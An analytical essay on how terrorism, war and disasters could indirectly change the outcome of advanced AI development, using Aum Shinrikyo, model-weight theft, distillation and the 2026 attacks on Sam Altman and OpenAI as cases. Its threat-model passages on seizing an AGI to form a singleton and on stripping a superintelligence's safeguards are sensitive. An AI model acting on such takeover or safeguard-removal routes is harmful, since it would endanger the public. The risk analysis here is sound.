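# How terrorism, war and other disasters could change the outcome of advanced AI development

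## What an indirect pathway is and what would have to be true

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts across most intellectual work. Many researchers worry that its development could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They mostly look for causes within the AI industry, such as how companies train and test their systems and how hard they compete. But a war, a pandemic, a terrorist attack or the collapse of a major state could also change how AI development goes, even if nobody involved was thinking about AI. Researchers have not settled how much such events matter or whether their overall effect would be harmful.

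One reason is that few people have looked. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) observed that people thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can competently do all the tasks humans do) usually imagine it appearing in a world much like the present one. Yet almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then. Kokotajlo listed dozens of possible changes, including a global catastrophe and the sudden destruction of a strategically important place. He brainstormed the list and gave each probability only a few seconds' thought, so it is useful for ideas but not for judging how likely anything is.

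Later work has the same gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses AI risks one at a time, though it notes that real risks are far more entangled and that developments outside AI may amplify them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that research on AI and war has dealt almost entirely with conflict between great powers, and they argue that smaller wars and armed groups deserve more attention.

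A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that outside events would matter much. AI development has a lot of money and momentum behind it, most disasters pass, and a disaster that slowed AI down might even help. These objections are serious, and they apply to some events much more than to others.

### Risk factors, and what the subject leaves out

The most useful concept here is the existential risk factor, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. A risk factor is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by other routes, whether or not it could cause one directly. A security factor lowers that chance. People who study existential risk usually sort it by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI, but Ord borrowed a second way of sorting it from public health. Smoking is not a disease, but health researchers can still ask how much disease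 would disappear if everyone stopped smoking. Ord put existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, and guessed that eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of it, which is more than one percentage point.

An indirect pathway is a chain of causes through which a risk factor that begins outside AI research, such as a war or a terrorist attack, changes the outcome of AI development. The change is always relative to the baseline, which is how AI development would have gone without the event.

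This excludes the danger people most often mean when they mention terrorism and AI together, that terrorists will use AI as a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a typical treatment, covers how AI could make biological weapons easier to develop and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure easier to carry out. Kempkey and colleagues estimate that kind of danger by multiplying the rate of attempted attacks by the share that succeed and the harm each one does, so they count only the harm of the attacks themselves. On an indirect pathway, the attackers may never have used an AI system, and what matters is how governments, companies and researchers act afterwards.

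The two overlap. An attack that used AI could start an indirect pathway if, for example, it led a government to take over the industry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that letting powerful AI spread to terrorists and rogue states also lets more actors do frontier research and makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange.

### What an event can change

The main input to AI development is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It depends on specialised chips, data centres and electricity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. On that trend, an event that froze the supply for a year would leave developers with a quarter of the training compute they would otherwise have had. AI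 development also needs money, which a recession can reduce, and skilled people, whom a war can redirect.

An event can also change who leads AI development and who controls it. Kokotajlo suggests that the sudden loss of a technology hub or a seat of government might break up the leading AI project and scatter its staff, or make some government more likely to do something radical. One radical step is securitisation, in which a government treats AI mainly as a matter of national security, with secrecy and state control. Control matters because developers want different things. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the builders of a powerful system may have "other goals, such as winning wars or maximising profits", and may not be trying to align it with human values at all.

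A disaster could also change how carefully and cooperatively developers work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and it takes time and compute that a hurried developer would rather spend elsewhere. Racing means taking less care in order to build advanced AI before a rival does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists three effects of racing: less ability to be careful, less of the necessary alignment research, and less chance of noticing signs of danger. An attack or a war that frightens governments could start or intensify a race even if it damaged no chips.

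Finally, an event can change when advanced AI arrives. Forecasts of that date are called AI timelines, and they can include the chance of an interruption. Most interruptions would delay advanced AI by months or years. A nuclear war or general collapse could delay it by a century or more, and a civilisation that recovered would have to start developing it again.

These changes usually happen together. A chip shortage delays every developer, but it delays the one with the largest stockpile least, so it affects who leads as well as when advanced AI is developed.

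### The five links

For an outside event to make the outcome of AI development worse, five things have to be true.

The event has to happen before the decisive period, when AI goes from automating its own development to surpassing human experts and many of the important choices become hard to undo. That may leave little time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group shortened its forecasts slightly again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Gan cites the group's estimate that, at full speed, it would take another year and a half to get from automated coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the scenario of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have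 arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not delayed it by ten years.

The length of the window matters a lot. A kind of disaster with a 2% chance of happening in any given year has about an 8% chance of happening at least once in four years, and about a 25% chance in fourteen. Somebody who expects advanced AI by 2030 should therefore worry a good deal less about outside events than somebody who expects it in 2040, at least for this link.

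The event also has to be large enough, and how large depends on what it changes. Physical pathways require an event on the scale of an industry, since an attack that killed a hundred people would barely affect the world's supply of chips or researchers. The same attack could still transform a country's politics, because political pathways require only an event that frightens or angers the right people.

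Next, the effect has to reach AI development, which can be a demanding condition. Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways smaller wars might make a loss of human control over AI more likely: combatants deploy systems in haste, they give those systems more information and authority, and nobody can easily inspect or shut down a failing system in a conflict zone. All three depend on the combatants getting AI capable enough to be dangerous in this way, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to forecast when that will happen.

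The effect then has to last until the decisive period. Some effects fade as factories reopen and public attention moves on. Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), points out in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* that societies have often recovered from wars surprisingly fast, and that even the two world wars are not noticeable in a graph of total world population. Laws, military programmes, new agencies and broken agreements seem more likely to persist than physical damage, which makes political pathways more plausible than physical ones, particularly for small events.

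Finally, the change has to be for the worse. An event can pass the other four tests easily and fail this one.

A chain like this is much less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the five links had a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 3% of the time; at 80% each, it would hold about a third of the time. But there are many kinds of event and many chains, so the total risk may not be low even if each chain is unlikely. Adding up the separate risks can also mislead. Kempkey and colleagues treat their pathways separately, and warn that this understates the danger where pathways reinforce one another and double-counts it where the same cause drives several of them.

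### Putting numbers on a pathway

The five links fit into a short formula:

change in risk = P(event) × P(AI development is affected, given the event) × (risk if affected − baseline risk)

P(event) is the chance that an event of the stated size happens in time. The second term is the chance that its effect reaches AI development and lasts. The bracket compares the risk of existential catastrophe from AI in the affected futures with what that risk would have been without the event.

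Here is an example in which every number is invented. Some kind of disaster has a 20% chance of happening before the decisive period. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that it changes AI development in a lasting way. Baseline risk is 10%, and in the affected futures it rises to 12%. Then

20% × 50% × (12% − 10%) = 0.2 percentage points

and overall risk goes from 10% to 10.2%. In the affected futures the risk went up by a fifth, which sounds serious, but nine futures in ten were not affected at all. Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on the comparison. It is far below Ord's guess for great-power war, although Ord was counting every route to catastrophe and the formula counts only AI. For a risk of this magnitude to the whole human future, it is not obviously negligible either.

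It is easy to get the bracket wrong because wars tend to break out when the world is already tense, and a tense world may be a dangerous place to develop AI whether or not war comes. Anyone who compares futures with and without a war will then attribute some of that existing danger to the war.

It is unclear how far to trust such figures. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that estimates of existential risk rest heavily on intuition, with little data to test them against, and that no evidence shows forecasting to be useful more than about five years ahead. Kempkey and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a chain of conditions when they assess terrorism and escalation to great-power war. They don't do this for loss of control, which they call the most speculative of their three subjects, because the result would be falsely precise. When they call an increase "likely", they are fairly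 confident of the direction but make no claim about the size. The formula seems most useful for checking arguments, because anyone who claims that an event would greatly raise AI risk has to say which of the three terms is large, and why.

### Why the effect could be good

The last term in the formula can be negative. If the affected futures in the example had a risk of 9%, the event would lower overall risk by 0.1 points.

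The most obvious way this could happen is through delay. When the AI Futures Project proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. Fear may also make people more cautious. Kempkey and colleagues allow that armed forces at war might prefer to deploy reliable systems slowly, since a failure in combat can be devastating.

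In Gan's model, extra time makes AI safer only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. In the model's main scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed safety limit allows, so researchers would need to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months with all of a company's compute devoted to safety, and more than 34 months if safety research were half as productive. These figures come from a scenario fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements, but they show how much the time needed depends on the productivity of safety research. Gan also separates the danger of moving to a more capable system from the danger of having existing systems in use. Slowing down does not reduce the first danger, and it prolongs exposure to the second.

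If a disaster delays AI by a year by cutting off the supply of chips, the delay should improve safety considerably less than a year's delay that developers choose. In Gan's model, the company's compute keeps growing while it waits, so after a year it can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. A disaster that cuts off the supply of chips delays AI by taking away compute that safety researchers would also need.

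The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways in which a deliberate pause could backfire, and several would apply equally to a delay that nobody chose:

- Hardware and algorithms keep improving during the delay, and AI then advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump.
- The work moves to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.
- Civilian projects give way to military ones, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work.
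- An economic slump leaves people seeing the world as a fight over limited resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might have helped to reduce.

Bostrom also thinks a pause does the most good late in development, once developers have something close to the finished system to study and test. A government could in principle time a pause for that stage, but a disaster may cause a delay years too early, when researchers can do the least with the extra time.

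Delay could still be good on balance, but knowing that an event would slow AI down is not enough to tell whether it would raise or lower the risk. An average can also hide differences between futures. If the risk were 10% without the event, and the event raised it to 12% in half of the affected futures and lowered it to 8% in the other half, the formula would give a change of zero even though the risk had changed in every one of them. Governments and AI companies would still have good reason to find out beforehand what separates the two halves, because much of the difference would probably lie in how they themselves responded.

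## Aum Shinrikyo and whether a small group could seize advanced AI

The most direct way for terrorists to change the outcome of AI development would be to seize an advanced system. This would be deliberate interference rather than an indirect effect, but if it were at all likely, it would matter more than the side effects of most attacks, so it makes sense to consider it first.

### One chance in eight

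The boldest estimate comes from *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's authority. The writer considers the kind of person who becomes a mass shooter, someone willing to sacrifice a great deal to make others suffer. The writer argues that such a person can kill only a tiny fraction of humanity with a gun, but could do vastly more harm with AGI.

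The writer thinks a small group could seize advanced AI. Researchers publish much of their work, and an attacker might get the rest by joining a company or stealing from it. Hacked computers might supply the processing power. An attacker could also save time by skipping the safety tests that a responsible developer would run.

For the attack to succeed, three conditions have to hold:

- At least one malicious actor exists.
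- At least one such actor obtains the code for AGI.
- At least one of those who obtain it uses it to establish a "singleton", a single agent in control of the world.

The writer considered all three "quite plausibly correct, and quite plausibly incorrect", so each gets a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives 1/8, which is very high given that Ord estimated the total existential risk over the coming century at only about one in six.

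The estimate applies only if AI has a hard takeoff, meaning that it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so fast that whoever has the system first can act before anyone catches up. Otherwise, a thief would have one system among many, and companies and governments with far more computers would have time to respond. Even the very fast progress that the AI Futures Project expects would give other developers months to react. Someone who gives a hard takeoff a 20% chance, and sees no chance of a takeover without one, should cut the estimate from 12.5% to 2.5%.

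The writer also treats the code as the main barrier and assumes an attacker could get computing power cheaply. Training a large model involves thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, which scattered home computers do badly.

The weakest part of the estimate is the use of 0.5 for probabilities that are unknown, because the answer then depends on how many conditions the writer lists, even when the facts are the same. The third condition could be split into finding enough compute, getting the system to work, and staying ahead of its original developers. With 0.5 for each of the resulting five conditions, the answer falls to 1 in 32. Merging the first two of the original three conditions instead would raise it to 1 in 4.

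The writer was not sure what argument could justify much lower probabilities, but the table below shows what effect they would have. All the figures assume a hard takeoff, and those after the first row are invented.

| Assumptions | A malicious actor exists | Obtains the system | Takes control first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong post | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| Taking control is harder | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1 in 80 |
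| Someone almost certainly exists, but theft is also harder | 99% | 10% | 5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Theft and control are both very hard | 99% | 2% | 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |

Near-certainty that a malicious actor exists can only double the result, while doubts about theft and control can divide it by hundreds.

The chance of success also depends heavily on where the malicious person works. One commenter on the post imagined trying it as a well-connected outsider, who would have to get a meeting with the head of an AI company (1%), become a trusted ally over the years (0.5%), have picked the company that builds AGI first (2%) and then find an opportunity to betray it (5%). Together, these give a chance of one in 20 million, though the commenter thought total commitment might raise it to one in 10,000. The commenter gave a malicious member of the core development team as much as a 50% chance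 of getting hold of the system.

Suppose 300 people have that kind of inside access. If one in a hundred would misuse it, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of them gets hold of the system. The commenter guessed that rate for people in general, based on how common psychopathy is. If only one in 10,000 would try, the chance is about 1.5%. The LessWrong writer objected that psychopaths tend to be selfish rather than malicious, and that very few people would take on so much work and risk to cause suffering. That seems plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on how rare such people are among AI researchers, which nobody has measured.

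### What Aum Shinrikyo had and what it achieved

No known group has tried to take over the world with stolen AI, so any test of the argument has to use a different kind of case. The best available is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, recounts that Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group had to bring on the apocalypse and that he would emerge as a new Christ.

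Aum also had far more resources than a lone killer. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the group grew out of a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and by 1995 had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. University of Pittsburgh lecture slides, citing a 1999 source, put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. That figure is second-hand, but Bleek also reports that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It recruited scientists and engineers, although most were young and inexperienced. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

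Aum also had plenty of time. Members committed their first murder in early 1989, six years before the subway attack, and later that year they killed a lawyer working against the group, along with his wife and child. A lawyer for the subway victims told iNFOnews, in *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025), that police could have prevented the attack if they had linked Aum to its earlier crimes. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a newspaper column saying that police had evidence that Aum was producing chemical weapons, but that no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

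The group's ambitions were enormous and often absurd. Members researched earthquake machines and plasma guns, and Aum bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Its biological programme was more serious, and Aum repeatedly tried to cause mass casualties with it between 1990 and 1993. As far as Bleek could establish, those attempts harmed nobody.

*25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, reports that Aum's chemical attacks killed 8 people and injured 140 in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, then killed 13 and injured more than 5,800 in Tokyo the following March. A fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020. *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, lists thirteen criminal cases against Asahara, which include 29 deaths. That total includes murders by ordinary means but not the 2020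 death. Prosecutors limited the number of cases to speed up the trial, so the full toll may be higher. Aum was rich, had thousands of members and worked for years, but its attacks came nowhere near ending the world.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues, gives the fullest explanation of why Aum did not do more harm. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the group. In the summary that Wittes reprints, Yuki and colleagues attribute much of Aum's failure to do more harm to how it organised itself. The leaders did the key weapons work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from skills they needed. The hierarchy made it easy to start and fund programmes, but it gave control to people who were badly placed to judge them.

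Even lax policing disrupted Aum's weapons work. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, Aum assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, Bleek reports, although the police did not know about the weapons work on the site. Lack of practical experience was another problem. Danzig said at the study's launch that biological work takes "a hands-on feel" that people acquire in a laboratory, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

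A group trying to seize advanced AI would probably face the same choice between secrecy and skill. It would need people who could run a system that hundreds of specialists had built, and any recruit might go to the police.

Yuki and colleagues also warn that a group's failed attempts may be a sign of worse to come. Aum never gave up after its accidents and failures, and some of its failures came before successes. Fox News reported that Danzig made the same point, saying that terrorist groups can seem "almost laughable" when they fail.

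Aum is also an imperfect guide because AI differs from chemical and biological weapons. Aum had to make its weapons from scratch and often failed. A copied AI system would work as well for a thief as for its owner, if the thief had the hardware to run it. On the other hand, Aum could fail for years and try again because its plans did not depend on being first. Anyone hoping to take over the world with AGI would have to outpace the companies that built it, and a failed attempt might alert them all.

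### Who would want to do it

Several replies to the LessWrong post dealt with motive, and one pointed to two essays by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thinks people misunderstand what terrorists want. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* collects evidence that terrorists mostly choose methods that work poorly for causing as much harm as possible or winning political concessions, which suggests that these aren't their main goals. Of 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% obtained their strategic demands. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* adds that the most common number of casualties in an attack is close to zero.

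*Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, by the political scientist Max Abrahms, reached a similar result. It studied 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations and found that they achieved three of their 42 policy objectives (7%). Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed. Robert Pape, by contrast, found that suicide terrorism won significant policy changes about half the time, but E-International Relations describes his work as the only empirical support for the view that terrorism is effective, and it covers only suicide attacks.

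Gwern argues that most people join terrorist groups for friendship, belonging and status. This would explain seemingly self-defeating habits such as rejecting generous compromises, fighting rival groups with the same goals, and refusing to disband after the original grievance is gone. People with those motives have little reason to spend years on a secret technical project.

Aum fits this account only in part. It attracted people who felt that their lives lacked purpose, and members of its inner circle found it hard to leave once they had taken part in crimes. But it also kept working on weapons of mass destruction for years. Gwern's argument is a good reason to expect few serious attempts of this kind, but it cannot rule them out.

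The success rates measure whether governments gave in to demands, but somebody who wants to destroy or rule the world is not asking for concessions. A more relevant base rate is that none of the 648 groups caused a global catastrophe. When something has happened in none of *n* independent cases, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which here is about 0.5% per group. The true figure is probably far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that. Very few of those groups tried to cause a global catastrophe, and none had advanced AI to steal. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001.

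The LessWrong writer replied that terrorists were not the main worry. Most of them want some political change and might stop once they had it, whereas a person who values suffering for its own sake would not. Another commenter cited a US Justice Department study as showing that mass shootings almost always come from a violent and traumatic background, a short-term crisis and easy access to firearms. The commenter argued that people in that state are unlikely to spend a decade working their way into an AI company. The writer accepted the point about mass shooters but not the conclusion, because one person among the world's eight billion might be enough.

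Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of people would like to exterminate humanity. But this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group's members would usually need to share the motive. Few belief systems could supply that motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest three: religious or similar beliefs that the world must end so that a better one can begin, forms of environmentalism that treat humanity as a disease, and the view that ending all life is the surest way to end suffering. They know of no non-state actor that has explicitly adopted the last.

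So the LessWrong writer may well have set the first probability too low, but the other two look much too high. A person who wants to do this and also has the ability, has the patience and is in the right place must be much rarer than a person who merely wants to.

### Building, stealing or downloading a system

A small group could in principle build an advanced AI system, but this has become less realistic as the field has grown. Fishman (2026) points out in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that advances in fundamental capabilities require computing power on a scale that generally only states and large firms control. With training compute doubling every six months, a group whose computing power stayed the same would fall behind by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. Even with a fortune like the one attributed to Aum, a group would struggle to buy, power and staff a large data centre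 in secret.

Stealing a finished system would avoid most of the cost of training. A thief would mainly want the model weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, is the standard study of how to protect them. According to Irregular's summary, it classifies attackers by capability, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced nation-state operations, and defines five levels of security for AI developers.

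In December 2026 the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) described security reviews of the two leading American companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third level. A company at that level can keep out criminal syndicates and other groups without state backing, but it cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. If the companies are just below that level, there is some doubt that they can keep out non-state groups. Still, they designed their defences with such groups in mind, so 50% looks far too high for a non-state group's chance of success, and theft by a government is much more plausible.

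Besides model weights, a group could try to steal the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with this knowledge, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. It is harder to contain than a file of weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. That makes leaks easier, but a small group could do little with a few leaked ideas without the people and machines to use them.

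A developer can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on an industrial scale to models including Claude and GPT. All six were companies with their own AI businesses, rather than small groups of extremists.

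A small group's easiest option is to download a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to use, and the best of these models are only some months behind the leading ones. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers think China's use of them is narrowing the gap with the United States. If a developer released the weights of an AGI, that would immediately meet the second of the LessWrong writer's conditions. But the third would become harder to meet, because everyone else could download the same system, and the leading companies would have a better one and far more compute to run it on. A small group could win from that position only if it had a very early or very sudden advantage.

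AI might still make small groups more dangerous in other ways. Fishman argues that it turns mediocre engineers into good ones and lets people who are not engineers build things, and he expects attacks using AI within a few years. He has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, and he offers no measurements. But his argument fits Aum's failure. Its leaders lacked certain skills and could not recruit people who had them without giving themselves away. A capable AI model running on a group's own computers might secretly supply some of that expertise. It would help less if the group lacked practical experience or its leaders refused advice.

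Terrorists may also be slow to take advantage of new technology. Fishman recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was making so little use of social media. Three years later, the group had adopted it in earnest. A similar delay would matter a good deal if the decisive period for AI is only a few years away. Better tools would also do little to help small groups overtake AI companies, which have even better tools. The tools are more likely to make ordinary attacks more frequent or more damaging.

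### What attackers could change without seizing anything

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because the ambitions of groups like Aum have far exceeded their abilities. However, they identify three ways it could happen.

In an existential attack, terrorists try to destroy humanity, either with their own weapon or by provoking states into using theirs. Seizing or building a superintelligence could be one such attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that the danger depends on the computing resources the system needs. Terrorists would struggle to get an enormous data centre, although a radicalised computer scientist with access to one might not. The attack would be much easier if a laptop and a cloud connection were enough. Existential attacks are a direct pathway, except for those that provoke a war between states,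 which could change the course of AI development even if the war fell far short of destroying humanity.

Existential spoilers are attacks that stop other people from preventing a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman's main example is a group that sabotages a mission to deflect an asteroid. Removing the safeguards from a superintelligence would be another direct example. An attack on an international summit about superintelligence, which they say states would need to protect, could work indirectly by preventing an agreement, and the attackers might not care about AI at all. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their argument published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, gives the similar case of nationalists who wreck peace talks between two nuclear powers because they dislike the terms.

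Spoiling of this kind may take only modest abilities, but the timing has to be right. Governments can reschedule a climate summit with little harm, whereas an approaching asteroid sets a fixed deadline. Talks about AI are somewhere in between. A few months' delay would probably matter little while advanced AI is still years away, but it could matter a great deal if a company was about to deploy the system under discussion.

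The third possibility, systemic harm, is always indirect. The attackers do not want to cause a global catastrophe, but the reaction to their actions makes one more likely. Governments may restrict research that would have helped prevent another disaster. They may move money and attention to counterterrorism, as the United States did after September 11, and neglect other dangers. Or they may overreact. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a state that hurriedly removes the safeguards from a superintelligence to hunt down a terrorist group. They also describe governments adopting mass surveillance out of a real concern for security, and later rulers using it to make their power permanent.

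Aum's weaknesses offer little reassurance, because an attack can change what a frightened government does even if it achieves nothing its perpetrators wanted. Gwern's own evidence supports this, since terrorism tends to strengthen hardliners and make compromise harder. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that even a crude assassination could lead to systemic harm if it set off a war between great powers. An attack on an AI company or its staff could be just as crude and would affect the industry more directly.

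Most such attacks will not affect existential risk, because they raise it only if some other danger is close at hand while governments are distracted or overreacting. How governments respond matters most, and they have more control over that than over whether someone attacks. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore recommend that states respond proportionately to terrorism and not let it distract them from larger dangers.

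## Attacks on AI companies and technology researchers

Someone who attacks the AI industry may only want to kill or frighten the people building an advanced system, without hoping to seize it. The best-known case so far took place in San Francisco in April 2026. It did little damage, so its importance for AI risk depends mostly on how companies, officials and peaceful campaigners reacted.

### The April 2026 attacks

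*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), gives the fullest account of the attacks on Sam Altman's property and OpenAI's headquarters. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached the company's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

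Moreno-Gama was carrying a document in three parts. In the first, the writer said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and apparent addresses of executives, board members and investors. He wrote that anyone who called on others to kill "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI to humanity, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. If the document is genuine, the motive was fear that AI would wipe out humanity.

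His lawyers gave reporters a different explanation, saying that he was having "an acute mental health crisis" and that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a person in a crisis can still act on a belief shared by people who are not in one.

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. California prosecutors charged him with crimes including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and he faces 19 years to life in prison, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). In May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession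 of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor for the area said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

Both cases were still pending in July, when a judge set a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not seeking this for now. Police had also looked into whether he had help. They were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police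 Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Early on 12 April, two days after the firebombing, two people in a car allegedly fired a gun near Altman's home. News reports often call this a second attack, but accounts conflict. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, Shapiro (2026) reports that bullets hit the house, according to police, but that it was unclear whether the two had targeted it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that there was no indication his home was a target. Police arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old for negligent discharge of a firearm, a charge that fits recklessness better than an assassination attempt. Without better evidence of a motive, it seems wrong to count this as an attack on the AI industry.

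### Whether the violence is growing

In November 2025, before the firebombing, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the man had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders and was still missing in April 2026.

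In early April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre project, and left a note reading "no data centers". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, describes the shooting as part of a wider backlash against data centres, in which residents mostly object to the electricity and water the centres use. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction have a very different grievance, so a policy that satisfied one group might do nothing for the other.

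In mid-April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found no clear trend of AI-related violence. This still seems right, because there are so few cases. If such incidents happened at random at a steady average of two a year, about one year in seven would have four or more. After a famous attack, journalists also pay more attention to incidents they might otherwise have ignored, and may connect unrelated events, as some probably did with the gunshot of 12 April.

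Growing unease about AI is still a reason to expect more attacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Stanford report in which 52% of people across the countries surveyed, and 64% of Americans, said that AI products made them nervous. Very few nervous people become violent, but the number who might do so probably grows with the number who are nervous. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, compared the mood to the unrest of the late nineteenth century, when industry changed faster than institutions could adapt.

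Peaceful opposition has had clearer results. In the same month, a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out every council member up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. That gives other local politicians a reason to take such opposition seriously.

### The 2011 parcel bomb in Mexico

The attack on Altman had a precedent in another field. In August 2011, a parcel bomb exploded at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City and injured two professors. A group called Individuals Tending toward the Wild, known as ITS from its Spanish name, claimed responsibility. ITS opposed modern technology, especially nanotechnology (the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules). It feared, among other things, that self-replicating machines would escape control and consume the living world. Like the document in the Altman case,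 ITS defended violence by pointing to a catastrophe that researchers might cause by accident.

There is no good reason to think that the bomb slowed nanotechnology research, which kept growing worldwide over the following decade. Mexico's share of it was small. Some Mexican researchers may have changed subjects or become more guarded about their work, but that effect would be too small to see in the worldwide totals.

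This is only weak evidence about AI, since few people would expect injuries to two professors to slow a field spread over thousands of laboratories. The longer campaign of Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, is a somewhat better test. Kaczynski, whom ITS admired, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. His victims included a computer scientist and the owner of a computer shop, but computers spread into ordinary homes and offices during those years.

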